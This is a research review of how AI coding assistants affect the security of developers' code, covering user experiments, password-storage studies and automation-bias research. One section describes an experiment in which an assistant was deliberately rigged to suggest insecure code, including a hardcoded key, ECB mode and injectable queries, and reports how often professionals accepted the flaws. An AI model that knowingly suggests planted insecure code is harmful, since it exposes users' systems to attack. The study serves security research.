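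The difference is also small in absolute terms, at less than one weakness per solution on either problem. The published counts work out to an average of 5.2 weaknesses with Copilot and 6.0 without it on the harder problem, and 2.5 with Copilot and 2.1 without it on the easier one. Of the 17 people with valid solutions to both problems, 8 scored higher with Copilot and 9 scored higher without it.

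Asare and colleagues suggest that people who struggled with the harder problem stopped worrying about security, while the quality of Copilot's suggestions stayed the same. This is plausible, but the result is so uncertain that there may be no real effect to explain.

Participants also rated the security of their solutions from 1 to 5, and 58% of the ratings were 4 or 5. On the harder problem, Copilot users were generally more confident than participants without it. Their code also scored a little higher, so their extra confidence may have been partly justified. On the easier problem, ratings had no clear relation to scores.

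### Professional developers and two security libraries

The most informative of the later experiments is *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, by Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026). It used professionals, a newer model and almost the same confidence question as Perry and colleagues. The team recruited 44 Java developers through the website Freelancer. Each did one task with Copilot, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and another without an AI tool. The team varied the order of the tasks and which one participants did with Copilot, and let everyone use the web. It told participants that it would judge their code for correctness and security.

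In the first task, participants had to use Java's standard library to open a server connection encrypted with TLS, the protocol behind secure websites. In the second, they had to write the authorization step of a desktop program that counts unread Gmail messages. This step used Google OAuth, which lets a program read someone's Google data without access to their password.

Everyone got the TLS task working, in an average of 14 minutes with Copilot and 26 without. On the harder OAuth task, 20 of 22 people (91%) produced working code with Copilot, compared with 10 of 22 (45%) without, and the average time was 23 minutes with Copilot and 62 without. Copilot's effect on whether the OAuth code worked was significant (p = 0.007) after the team adjusted for differences in background.

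Two reviewers then looked for known misuses in the code that worked or nearly worked. They found at least one in every program, whether or not it was written with Copilot.

| Task | Misuse | With Copilot | Without Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLS | Outdated or unspecified protocol version | 18 of 22 | 19 of 22 |
| TLS | Accepts any certificate | 1 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| TLS | No hostname check | All | All |
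| OAuth | Application's secret stored unprotected | All | All |
| OAuth | No `state` value | All | All |
| OAuth | No PKCE | All | All |
| OAuth | No check that the service is really Google | All | All |
| OAuth | Unencrypted connection | None | 2 |

A hostname check confirms that a certificate belongs to the server the program meant to reach. Without it, an attacker with a valid certificate for another site can pose as that server. The `state` value is a random number that links Google's reply to the user's own request, which stops an attacker from substituting their own reply. PKCE proves that the program collecting the authorization code is the one that asked for it. Some participants also saved access tokens without being asked to, always unencrypted.

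The default settings of Java's TLS library seem to have mattered more than Copilot. The library checks certificates automatically, and 41 of the 44 developers left that check in place. It doesn't check hostnames unless the programmer adds the check, and none of the developers did.

Mousavi and colleagues conclude that Copilot introduced no additional security risk in this setting. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because an assistant can't raise the failure rate if everyone fails without help. The test was also strict. It failed programs that didn't name a TLS version as well as those that accepted forged certificates, although the danger of the first flaw depends on the defaults of the Java installation. As with the shopping list, an assistant can increase the amount of flawed code that is ready to ship without raising the rate of flaws. Copilot doubled the number of working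 OAuth programs, and therefore also the number of working programs with these flaws.

### How secure the professionals thought their code was

After each task, participants rated their agreement with "I believe that I solved this task securely". The head counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Task | Agreed, with Copilot | Agreed, without Copilot | Disagreed, with Copilot | Disagreed, without Copilot |
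|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth | 17 of 22 (77%) | 14 of 22 (64%) | 2 | 5 |
| TLS | 14 of 22 (64%) | 17 of 22 (77%) | 1 | 3 |

People who had Copilot were more confident on the OAuth task and less confident on the TLS task. The difference was three people on each task, and Fisher's exact test gives p of about 0.5 for each. Across both tasks, agreement was equal, at 31 of 44 ratings in each condition.

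The best evidence that Copilot affected confidence is in the "disagreed" columns. Participants acknowledged that their code was insecure in only 3 of 44 ratings with Copilot, compared with 8 of 44 without it. Mousavi and colleagues found that Copilot had no statistically significant effect on these self-assessments, and a rough test comparing the two counts gives a p-value of about 0.2, so a modest effect is still possible.

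Overconfidence was common in both conditions. In about 70% of all ratings, developers agreed that the solution was secure, although the reviewers found no fully secure programs. Anyone who had measured only the Copilot condition would have seen the same 70% and might have blamed the assistant for the overconfidence.

### What they asked Copilot, and what a follow-up prompt fixed

Seven of the 44 participants mentioned security in a prompt, but five of them had only pasted wording from the task description. The other two raised it deliberately, and both had rated themselves as highly familiar with security.

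One participant got the OAuth program working and then asked Copilot to review it "from a security perspective". Copilot recommended encrypted storage for credentials, among other things, but the participant finished the task without making the changes.

The other participant began the TLS task by telling Copilot it was a security expert. Copilot's first answer had all three TLS misuses in the table, including code that accepted any certificate, along with advice to replace that code before real use. When the participant asked Copilot to double-check the security, it restored proper certificate checking.

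Mousavi and colleagues then reopened the 38 Copilot conversations that were still available and added one more prompt, "Please review the code and improve it based on security best practices". Copilot fixed 13 of 14 protocol version errors and the one case where the code accepted any certificate. It also added 42% of the missing hostname checks and recommended one in 45% of the remaining cases.

The OAuth programs improved much less. Copilot advised protecting secrets and tokens, but the application's secret was already in the code or in a local file, and its suggestions for tokens, such as hidden files, were inadequate. It neither fixed nor mentioned the missing `state` value, PKCE or check on the service's identity. GPT-4o could evidently write a safer TLS connection than it had first offered, and the request got it to do so. A developer who relied on the same request for OAuth would have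 received some sensible advice but kept most of the flaws, and might have been more confident than before.

### Comparing the designs

Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, found no significant difference in security between developers who used Google's Gemini and those who used no AI. Biolo and colleagues are studying how people repair flawed code but have so far reported only a pilot with eight PhD students.

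In the pilot, each student tried to repair two Python programs with GPT-4o mini and two without it. Students could run one set of tests as they worked, and a hidden set checked for other ways to exploit the program. Two of the 16 unassisted attempts were "fake fixes", which leave the program working but still open to attack, and none of the 16 assisted attempts were. The team had expected the assistant to cause more fake fixes. The pilot is far too small to settle the question, and the team plans to repeat the experiment with 60 freelance developers.

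| Study | Model | Participants | Language | Security announced? | Security result | Confidence measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perry and colleagues | codex-davinci-002 | 47, mostly students | Python, JavaScript, C | Yes | 19% of answers secure with AI, 31% without (p = 0.056) | Rated own code; higher with AI, no significance test |
| Sandoval and colleagues | code-cushman-001 | 58, nearly all students | C | At recruitment | Severe flaws per line no more than 10% higher with AI (p = 0.04) | None |
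| Asare and colleagues | Copilot | 25, mostly graduate students | C | Yes | No significant difference (p = 0.44 and 0.36) | Rated own code; higher with AI on the harder problem, no significance test |
| Mousavi and colleagues | Copilot with GPT-4o | 44 professionals | Java | Yes | No fully secure code in either condition | Rated own code; no significant effect |
| Jost and colleagues | Gemini, free and paid | 159, mostly developers | Python | Yes | No significant difference | Trust in Gemini |
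| Biolo and colleagues (pilot) | GPT-4o mini | 8 PhD students | Python | Yes | 8 of 16 repairs passed the security tests with AI, 7 of 16 without | Helpfulness only |

### Why the security results differ

The experiments may disagree less than their summaries suggest. Mousavi and colleagues say the shopping list experiment found an increase in critical flaws of at most 10%, but the observed rate per line fell. They also credit Copilot with improving security on complex tasks in Asare and colleagues' experiment, where the difference was not significant (p = 0.36). The pooled result from Stanford, which pointed toward harm, just missed significance. Most of these results are compatible with either moderate harm or none.

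Most of the samples are too small to reliably detect anything but a large difference between developers who use an assistant and those who don't. For example, if an experiment has 22 people in each group and half of the unassisted group write secure code, a standard power calculation shows that the assisted group's rate would have to be about 13% or lower for the experiment to have at least an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

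If the differences are real, the choice of tasks is probably the main reason. Egli and Balebako ran 13 exercises through five OpenAI models and found that the exercise predicted whether the code was correct better than the model did. The few security warnings also clustered by exercise. The Stanford tasks included encryption and signing, for which a person could find a good method on the web but the old model often suggested a bad one. The shopping list task mostly exposed memory errors, which students and models made at about the same rate. Nobody succeeded at the TLS and OAuth tasks, with or without help.

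The rules for scoring broken code matter too. Egli and Balebako recommend testing first whether code works and scoring security only if it does, so that researchers don't mistake a broken program for an insecure one. Most of the later experiments did something similar. But in an experiment with people, this rule can undo the benefit of random assignment. The 10 developers who got OAuth working without Copilot were probably stronger programmers than the 20 who got it working with Copilot, because some of the 20 would have failed without it. Comparing these two groups would make Copilot look worse than it is. The Stanford team kept broken answers in its totals. The assisted group had more of them on the signing task, so this also counted against the assistant.

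People also used the assistants differently across the experiments. Participants at Stanford copied answers from a separate panel, while students in the shopping-list experiment received short completions within their own code. Copying a whole answer probably leads to less checking than accepting a line at a time, but no experiment varied this while keeping the model and tasks the same. Whether participants were students explains less of the difference in results, since students took part in the experiment that suggested harm and in two that didn't.

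### Why the confidence results differ

Only three of these experiments asked people to rate the security of their own code. Participants were more confident with the assistant on every task in the Stanford experiment and on the harder of the two problems in Asare and colleagues' experiment, but neither team reported a significance test. The third experiment, with professionals, tested for an effect on confidence and found no significant one. The claim that assistants raise confidence is therefore plausible but has little support so far.

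Experience with the tool might explain part of the difference. The Stanford participants used a new kind of assistant before ChatGPT existed, and a fluent answer may have impressed them more than it would someone who has seen Copilot make mistakes. But most of Asare and colleagues' participants were also first-time users, and their ratings rose on only one of the two problems.

Another possibility is that people judge security partly by whether the program works. Copilot doubled the number of working OAuth programs, and its users were more confident on that task. On the TLS task, where everyone's program worked, Copilot users were no more confident than the others. An assistant could then raise confidence by helping more people get a working program, even if they trusted its code no more than their own. A first check would be to compare the ratings of only those people whose OAuth code worked,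 but with 10 such people in the unassisted condition, this could detect only a very large difference.

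## Developers seldom ask the assistant for security

When a prompt describes only what the code should do, the model often leaves out security protections. The developer, with the same description in mind, checks only whether the code works. In the Stanford experiment, 1.0% of prompts mentioned security, and only two of the 44 professionals studied by Mousavi and colleagues raised it on their own initiative, although both teams had told participants that security mattered. Developers had the habit of overlooking security before AI assistants existed, and the best evidence for it comes from studies of how they store passwords.

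### Password storage before AI assistants

If a website stores passwords as plain text, anyone who copies the database has every password. A safer site stores a hash, the output of a function that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse, and compares it with the hash of what the user types at each sign-in. Developers should also add a salt, a random value for each user, so that attackers can't look hashes up in a ready-made table. Attackers can still guess passwords one at a time, so good schemes such as bcrypt are deliberately slow to compute. MD5 and a single pass of SHA-256 are fast, which lets attackers try many guesses quickly.

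Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, gave 20 computer science students a working day to write the registration code for a university social network in Java. They asked half the students to store the passwords securely. They told the other half that the study was about the usability of Java frameworks, and didn't mention security. They scored the code from 0 to 7, with points for hashing, salting, using a slow hash function and other measures. A score of 6 matched current industry practice.

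None of the ten students without the instruction protected the passwords, though seven got the storage working. Five had a framework with a ready-made function for secure password storage, but none used it. Of the ten students with the instruction, seven added some protection and four scored 6. Students' ratings of their own knowledge were a poor guide to how securely they stored passwords. One student without the instruction rated their knowledge of secure password storage at 7 out of 7 but stored the passwords in plain text. Another, who had the instruction, rated theirs at 2 and scored 6.

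In a pilot for the same study, some students who weren't given the instruction finished the task, then went back and added password security after seeing questions about it in the closing questionnaire. Evidently they were able to add it but hadn't thought it was needed.

Students might behave differently when real users are at risk, and many said so. In *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019) tested this by posing as a start-up that had lost its developer and hiring 43 freelancers to finish its registration page. They excluded one who suspected a study. Among the rest, 13 of the 21 whose instructions mentioned secure storage hashed the passwords in their first submission, compared with 4 of the 21 whose instructions didn't (p = 0.03 after correction for multiple tests).

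This count includes people who used MD5 without a salt. Counting only people with a published score of 6 leaves five with the instruction and two without it. So the instruction persuaded many more freelancers to try, but few of those who tried did it well.

Several freelancers said that security belongs in the client's description of the job. When the supposed start-up asked one of them to protect the passwords, he replied, "I cannot find it in requirements", and wanted another €20. Thirty freelancers claimed afterwards that they store passwords securely even when nobody tells them to, but 14 of them had first submitted insecure code.

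### The same task with an assistant

Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, repeated the task with AI tools available. They ran a laboratory study with 21 students in 2023 and an online study with 80 freelancers in 2024. In both, they randomly assigned people to one of four conditions: no extra instruction, an instruction to use an AI tool, an instruction to store the password securely, or both instructions. People without the AI instruction could still use AI.

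The laboratory results are hard to compare because only eight of the 21 students got the storage working. None of the five students without extra instructions did, so their lack of password protection is weak evidence of what they would have done next. Four of the five students with both instructions submitted working code that hashed the passwords.

In the screen recordings, one student who had been told to use AI but given no security instruction asked ChatGPT about validating passwords. The reply recommended bcrypt in the middle of a list of functional suggestions, and the student adopted everything except bcrypt. In the interview, the student said they hadn't been aware of security but would have stored the password securely at a company. Another student, who did have the security instruction, also got unrequested advice to hash and salt, but carried on trying to make the program work.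 Students explained such omissions by saying that they wanted working code first, hadn't realized the task needed security, or that "it did not appear to be required".

Asking for security could make up for missing knowledge. Two students who didn't know what a salt was asked ChatGPT for secure storage, copied code that included one, and scored 5.5 and 6. But a follow-up request could undo the benefit. A student who had trouble importing bcrypt told ChatGPT they couldn't add libraries and asked how to hash a password. ChatGPT suggested SHA-256 without a salt, and the student scored 2.

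The online study had 20 freelancers in each condition, and they knew it was research. The head counts below come from the scores that Yardim and colleagues published for each participant's first submission.

| Instruction | Plain text | Hashed | Scored 6 | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 4 | 4 | 1.3 |
| Use AI | 17 | 2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Store securely | 3 | 16 | 10 | 4.0 |
| Both | 6 | 14 | 9 | 3.3 |

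Some rows don't add up to 20 because two submissions didn't work and one scored 0 without counting as plain text. "Plain text" here includes Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse. In one passage, Yardim and colleagues report seven plain-text submissions for the last row, but their table and their total of 41 are consistent with six.

Freelancers in each condition with the security instruction scored significantly higher than those in each condition without it. The instruction to use AI made no significant difference by itself. Of the 40 freelancers who had the security instruction, 31 said they would have stored the passwords securely without it. The 40 who did not have it are a fair comparison, and six of them stored the passwords securely.

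Without the security instruction, 3 of the 22 freelancers who reported using AI hashed the passwords at first, as did 3 of the 18 who didn't. With the instruction, 22 of 24 AI users and 8 of 16 non-users did. Participants chose whether to use AI, so the AI users' higher rate with the instruction may partly reflect other differences between the groups. Of the eight non-users who had the security instruction but didn't hash the passwords at first, six had also ignored a request to use AI, so they may have been skimming instructions in general. The low rate among AI users without the security instruction is harder to dismiss, because their tools could produce bcrypt code in seconds, yet nearly all of them stored readable passwords at first. A newer assistant might hash passwords without being asked, which would help with this particular task.

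Yardim and colleagues also credit AI with raising scores since the 2019 field study, in which the average was 0.4 without a security instruction and 1.8 with one, but their own data cast doubt on this. Three of the four freelancers who hashed passwords without any instruction did so without AI, and freelancers who received only the security instruction and used no AI averaged 3.7. Better libraries or a different pool of freelancers could explain much of the rise.

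### What professional engineers put in the first prompt

In the password studies, researchers inferred from the finished code that people hadn't asked for security. For *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) looked directly at the prompts. They interviewed 15 professional software engineers about security and AI tools, then observed 14 of them coding with Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each engineer chose a task close to their usual work: adding a feature to a website, setting up a new project or fixing a bug. None of the task descriptions mentioned security.

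None of the 14 mentioned security in their first prompt either, although they had just spent about half an hour discussing it. (Bappy and colleagues say in one passage that 12 left it out, probably confusing this figure with the 12 who caught no unstated flaw.) Even an engineer who had said in her interview that AI "often focuses on functionality and readability, not security by default" left security out of her first prompt.

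The website task shows how a purely functional request can lead to a flaw. Engineers had to write an endpoint, an address to which a program can send data, that updates a user's profile. The description specified that the incoming data would contain a user number, a display name and a short biography. Code can find out whose profile to change in two ways:

```python
user_id = request.json["user_id"]   # whoever the sender names
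user_id = session["user_id"]        # whoever is signed in
```

With the first line alone, the code does exactly what the description asked for, but anyone can edit anyone's profile by sending a different number. One engineer saw at once that Gemini had written it this way and that the code needed a check. Another, working on the bug, asked after the first fix whether any security concerns remained. Gemini then raised the risk of attackers flooding the service with traffic, which he admitted he hadn't considered. No one else caught a problem that the task hadn't stated.

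Bappy and colleagues expected security behaviour to depend on whether engineers started their careers before, during or after the spread of AI tools. They found no reliable relationship, but their study could hardly have detected one. One of the six engineers in the earliest cohort succeeded, as did one of the four in the middle cohort and none of the four in the latest, so a single different result would change the comparison. The cohorts also differed little in experience, since nobody had more than five years. Two members of the "pre-AI" group had only two years, which is hard to reconcile with a start before 2022.

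### Whether security has moved from writing to reviewing

Bappy and colleagues conclude from the interviews and sessions that AI assistants shift security thinking from writing code to reviewing it. A developer who types a database query by hand may remember partway through that the input could be hostile, but one who asks for the whole function describes its purpose and sees the query only when it is finished. The developer then has to think about security during review, while also wanting to move on.

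This mechanism is plausible, and some engineers described it in themselves. One said that with AI tools "security considerations take a backseat in my head", and another said he used to think through edge cases more. But a third said he did the same things as always, and all of them were relying on memory. Everyone in the study coded with an assistant, so the sessions can't show whether using one changed how they worked.

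The password studies also cast doubt on the assumption that developers used to handle security while writing code. Before AI assistants, none of the ten students without a security instruction thought of protecting passwords while writing the code, and only 4 of 21 freelancers did. If developers rarely considered security at that stage unless someone asked, there was less security work to move to review. At the review stage, 12 of the 14 engineers caught nothing beyond the stated task, so most of them seem to have overlooked security at both stages.

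The sessions may overstate how seldom developers ask for security. They lasted 45 to 60 minutes, of which the interview took 35 on average, leaving little time for a careful review. One engineer was satisfied with his result but said that "in actual job life, I wouldn't be". People who prompt in several rounds may also leave security for a later round, so the first prompt alone may understate how often they ask for it. The interview, however, should have reminded participants of security and made them more likely to ask.

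A proper test would have the same engineers do comparable tasks with and without an assistant, in random order, and record when each first addresses security. If the claim is right, they should first do so later with the assistant, typically after the code exists. If the assistant only reduces attention to security, they should address it less often at every stage.

### Not knowing, not asking, or assuming the tool handles it

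A prompt without a security requirement doesn't show why the developer left it out. The developer may not know that the code needs protection, may know but not ask, or may assume that the assistant adds it anyway. Teaching helps in the first case, a written requirement may be enough in the second, and in the third the developer needs to learn what the tool does by default.

In the online study, Yardim and colleagues asked everyone who had stored passwords in plain text to revise their submission. Of the 32 who had started without a security instruction, 16 then scored 6, another 12 used a weaker hash, and 4 still left the passwords readable. So half of them had the means to meet the industry standard from the start but hadn't been asked to. That doesn't prove they knew how to do it unaided, because 11 of the 16 reported using AI, and everyone could search the web.

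The lack of knowledge is clearest in people who believed they had already protected the passwords. Some freelancers in the online study refused to revise Base64 code because they thought the passwords were "encrypted". In the earlier field study, one freelancer said his Base64 version was "very tough to decrypt". When asked for security, such a person will confidently give a wrong answer unless the assistant corrects them.

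There is less evidence that people assume the tool takes care of security. One engineer told Bappy and colleagues that AI "should know about these things better than me". But 14 of the 21 students in the laboratory study said they didn't trust AI on security, and most of them didn't ask it for security unless told to. Even so, someone who is sceptical in an interview can still take a default for granted while working.

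A better experiment would ask developers, as soon as they finish the task, what protects the code from attack. Those who had relied on the assistant would probably name it. All the developers would then try to find and fix the flaws without the assistant or the web, which would identify those who knew enough about security but hadn't asked the assistant for it. To test the effect of assumptions about the assistant, researchers could remind everyone before the task that attackers will target the code. They could tell a random half that the assistant adds standard protections by default and the other half that it adds them only on request. If the second group asked for security more often, their beliefs about the assistant would be the reason, since both groups would have had the same reminder.

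## Automation bias and unchecked acceptance

Even a developer who is thinking about security has to decide how closely to read each suggestion. Psychologists have studied this kind of decision since the 1990s, mostly with pilots and with students in simple flight simulators. They developed their theory of automation bias from work on cockpits and control rooms, so it has to be adapted somewhat before it applies to code.

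### Omissions and commissions

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, distinguishes two kinds of error. A person makes an omission error when they miss a problem because an automated aid failed to detect it. They make a commission error when they follow the aid's instruction without checking it against other information, or despite contradictory information.

A developer who accepts a database query that is open to SQL injection makes a commission error. Storing passwords in plain text because the assistant never mentioned hashing is closer to an omission error, and is probably harder for a reviewer to spot because no line of code looks wrong.

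Complacency, a related idea, means monitoring an automated system less than one should, typically because other tasks compete for attention. In a 2010 review of the research, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. If so, someone may follow a system's bad advice because their attention is elsewhere, even if they don't trust the system over their own judgment.

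A developer can accept a flawed suggestion in at least three ways: by not reading it, by reading it without taking it in, or by noticing something odd and assuming the assistant had a reason for it. The finished code is the same in each case, so a count of accepted flaws can't show which one happened.

### Eighty students and an unreliable monitor

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the classic experiment on automation bias in 1999. Eighty undergraduates used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them also had an automated monitor that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. The researchers told this half that the monitor could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right. Across 100 events, the monitor failed to announce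 six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

Participants with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Participants with the monitor also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the gauges and map on the same screen contradicted them. Nine of the 39 people in this analysis followed all six, and only one followed none. Aviation Today (2000) wrote that the difference between the two groups should "set off alarm bells" about cockpit design.

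But the monitor also helped. On the 88 events it handled correctly, people with it responded correctly to 83.0 on average, compared with 71.9 for people without it. Over all 100 events, the averages were 88.7 and 83.7. Someone who always followed the monitor would have scored 88. Participants with the monitor caught between five and six of its twelve mistakes on average but responded incorrectly to five of the events it got right, so their own judgment added only 0.7 correct responses overall.

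They relied heavily on the monitor even though they underestimated its reliability. On average, they guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%.

### What makes people check less

People check an automated system less when it has a good record. In Skitka's table of correlations, participants who thought the monitor gave wrong instructions more often made fewer errors of both kinds (−0.35 for omissions and −0.44 for commissions), although a sentence in the text mistakenly states the reverse. A visible failure can change people's behaviour more than a long run of successes. But developers usually can't see a security flaw when they accept the code, so they mostly see the assistant produce code that works.

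Workload has a similar effect. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency appears when people handle several tasks at once, as the students with the joystick did. Time pressure probably works the same way, because a person in a hurry can skip a check without anything obviously going wrong.

People may also feel that checking is somebody else's job. Participants who agreed that the monitor let them offload responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). They answered after the task, so some may have been describing what they had just done rather than a belief that caused it.

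Having a second person watch doesn't necessarily reduce errors. In a follow-up with 144 students, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, with both members of each pair responsible for watching the instruments. The pairs made as many omission and commission errors as the people who worked alone. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction from the monitor made no difference, and telling people in training that they must verify its instructions had no significant effect. Training that explained omission and commission errors reduced the average number of wrong instructions people followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but didn't reduce omissions.

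The participants were students doing an unfamiliar task for course credit, and the second member of each pair also had arithmetic problems to solve. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a colleague's review will catch what the developer skipped, since each may be relying on the other to check the code.

### Rare flaws are easier to miss

As assistants improve, developers will see fewer flawed suggestions, and this may make them worse at noticing the ones that remain. This would be an example of the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. When tools were rare, people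 were also much quicker to decide that an image contained none.

Part of the low-prevalence effect is that people become more willing to answer "nothing there", which in a code review would mean a higher criterion for reporting a flaw. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that low prevalence typically reduces both hits and false alarms, and that people also seem to stop searching sooner. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that many misses were hasty responses that people corrected when they had the chance, which challenged the idea that people fail to see rare targets.

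The effect also depends on how rare each type of target is. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15%. Something similar could happen with code, since models in Veracode's tests avoided SQL injection far more often than cross-site scripting. Developers who rarely see an injectable query may stop looking for one, even if they see plenty of other flaws.

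Laboratory attempts to help people miss fewer rare targets have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and others tried seven remedies, including having two people search together and forcing people to respond more slowly. The only one that increased detection was inserting bursts of trials with many targets and telling people how they had done, but it also produced more false alarms.

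Code review differs from these tasks. Someone looking at a photograph knows what a tool looks like and decides within seconds, while a developer may not know which flaw to look for and can take as long as they like. The size of the effect may therefore be quite different for code, though it is reasonable to guess that it runs in the same direction.

The following invented numbers show how the effect would change the number of flaws a developer accepts. Suppose the developer receives 1,000 suggestions from each of three models and accepts all the sound ones.

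| Model | Flawed suggestions | Share of flaws missed | Flaws accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 400 | 30% | 120 |
| Slightly safer | 300 | 45% | 135 |
| Much safer | 50 | 60% | 30 |

With the much safer model, the developer misses twice the share of flaws but accepts only 30 flawed suggestions, down from 120 with the old model. If later tests and reviews miss half of the accepted flaws in both cases, the number that ship falls from 60 to 15. The developer's confidence is also better founded, even though she checks less well, because the flawed share of the suggestions she accepts falls from 17% (120 of 720) to 3% (30 of 980).

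A slightly safer model can lead a developer to accept more flawed code. If the model makes a quarter fewer mistakes but she becomes careless enough that the share of flaws she misses rises by more than a third, more flaws get through. This effect has a limit. A developer who starts by missing 30% of flaws can at most miss all of them, about 3.3 times that share. A model that cuts the number of flawed suggestions by more than that factor must therefore reduce the number she accepts, however careless she becomes. The remaining flaws could still be more serious, which these totals would not show.

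### How often professionals accepted planted flaws

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2023) ran the clearest test of unchecked acceptance in programming. In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, they gave professional developers an AI assistant rigged to suggest insecure code. The 30 developers came from three companies and averaged ten years of programming experience. Ten had a tool that wrote code from an English description, ten had one that completed code as they typed, and ten had no AI tool. The team didn't mention the tampering or its interest in security.

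All participants did three Python tasks, which contained four planted flaws in total. The first task was to encrypt social security numbers. The tools suggested a fixed key, which anyone who sees the source code can read, and an encryption mode called ECB, which reveals patterns because it turns identical blocks of text into identical blocks of output. The second task was to write a database query, and the tools suggested building it by joining strings. The third was to look up an internet address by running an operating system command, and the tools suggested code that could let a user add their own commands.

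The table gives the number of people out of ten, except that one person without a tool failed the encryption task.

| Flaw | Accepted from writing tool | Flawed code, writing tool | Accepted from completion tool | Flawed code, completion tool | Flawed code, no tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed key | 9 | 10 | 4 | 8 | 4 of 9 |
| ECB mode | 8 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 1 of 9 |
| SQL injection | 9 | 9 | 3 | 8 | 9 |
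| Command injection | 7 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

People using the writing tool kept the planted flaw in 33 of 40 cases (83%), compared with 13 of 40 (33%) for people using the completion tool. The people using the completion tool weren't necessarily more careful. Most of them began by searching the web, and the tool made no suggestion when they pasted in a complete piece of code, so they may never have seen the planted flaw in many of the other 27 cases.

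A high acceptance rate doesn't by itself show that a tool caused harm. Nine of the ten people with the writing tool accepted the injectable query, but nine of the ten without a tool wrote one themselves. The tool did the most harm on tasks that people did well without it. Eight people with the tool used ECB mode, compared with one of the nine who finished the task without it (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.005). For command injection, the split was seven to two (p ≈ 0.07).

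Both tools suggested the flaw whenever someone asked for the relevant code, so the experiment has no false-alarm rate and can't measure the developers' sensitivity (d′).

### What the developers checked

Most of the developers with the writing tool checked whether the code worked, but not whether it was secure. They typed a short description, skimmed the result for its logic and submitted it if the output looked right. Four of them weren't confident that they understood the code and only tested whether it met the task's requirements. One developer rejected the tool's code on two tasks, but for a reason unrelated to security. He said he would be "totally okay" with using code from these tools "if I knew these tools worked for sure".

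Errors and deadlines also led developers to accept insecure suggestions. One developer using the completion tool had chosen a secure encryption mode, but then his program failed for an unrelated reason. While he was trying to fix it, the tool suggested ECB, an insecure mode, and he accepted it without question. When he then got an error about the key length, he also accepted the tool's fixed key. "I wasn't up for figuring out the key length", he explained. Another developer tried to generate a random key, ran into errors, and settled for the fixed one because time was short.

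One developer avoided the code-writing tool on the third task. She had noticed on an earlier task that if she used it before thinking for herself, "I'd end up thinking its suggested code was the only way to go". This problem differs from trusting the tool too much, because a developer can doubt a suggestion and still not consider another way to do the job.

The flaw counts may be slightly too low. Oh and colleagues present one developer's answer to the third task as an example of secure code. As printed, the code rejects input containing a vertical bar or a percent sign and passes everything else to the operating system. A semicolon also separates commands on Unix systems, so an attacker could still use one to add a command. The developer's description of the filter as "some basic defenses" was about right, but the researchers counted the code as safe.

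### Biased actions in everyday coding

In *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026) watched seven students and seven professionals think aloud while working for an hour each on their own or open-source projects. The researchers divided the recordings into 2,013 actions, such as editing a line or writing a prompt, and labelled each with any cognitive biases they saw in it.

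The researchers found at least one bias in 456 of the 808 actions that involved an AI model (56.4%), compared with 43.7% of the 1,205 actions that didn't. So the developers often acted in ways the researchers considered biased even without AI, and somewhat more often with it. The paper's abstract wrongly gives 56.4% as the share of all biased actions that involved a model, which is 46% according to the counts.

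The category closest to automation bias is what the team calls suggester preference, which means preferring suggestions from an automated or more systematic source without evidence that they are better. It appeared in 102 of the actions with a model and in 10 of the 14 people. One developer, who was building a dashboard for a website, "did not want to deal with HTML" and asked ChatGPT to write it all in Python. He pasted in the answer without reading it. When it failed, he did the same with another assistant, and after seven minutes he had a version that ran without errors. The most common category, instant gratification, appeared in 156 actions and includes accepting code because it runs now despite likely trouble later. The team recorded only 14 cases of anyone ignoring a suggestion.

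It is hard to say how many of these actions were mistakes, because the researchers decided what counted as biased by discussion, with no outside standard of what the developer should have done. Developers later undid or discarded 29.8% of the biased actions with a model, almost the same as the 29.5% for all actions with a model. For suggester preference, the figure was only 22%. Accepting the suggestion may usually have been fine, or the developers may never have noticed what was wrong, as would be likely with a security flaw. The researchers weren't studying security, so their data can't show which explanation is right. The statistical tests also treat the 2,013 actions as independent, although they came from only 14 people, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

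### What developers say about trust

For *Using AI Assistants in Software Development*, Klemmer, Horstmann and colleagues (2024) interviewed 27 software professionals and analysed 190 Reddit posts and comments. The professionals generally mistrusted AI assistants' suggestions, yet widely used the assistants for security-critical work such as writing code, finding vulnerabilities and threat modelling. They said they checked AI code much as they checked code written by people.

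That is only moderately reassuring, because the researchers recorded what people said about their checking and didn't observe it. The participants were also unusually confident, averaging 55.4 on a scale of confidence in secure development, compared with 24.1 for an earlier sample of freelancers. A check that suits a colleague's code may also be too light for an assistant's, because a colleague can usually explain why they wrote it that way.

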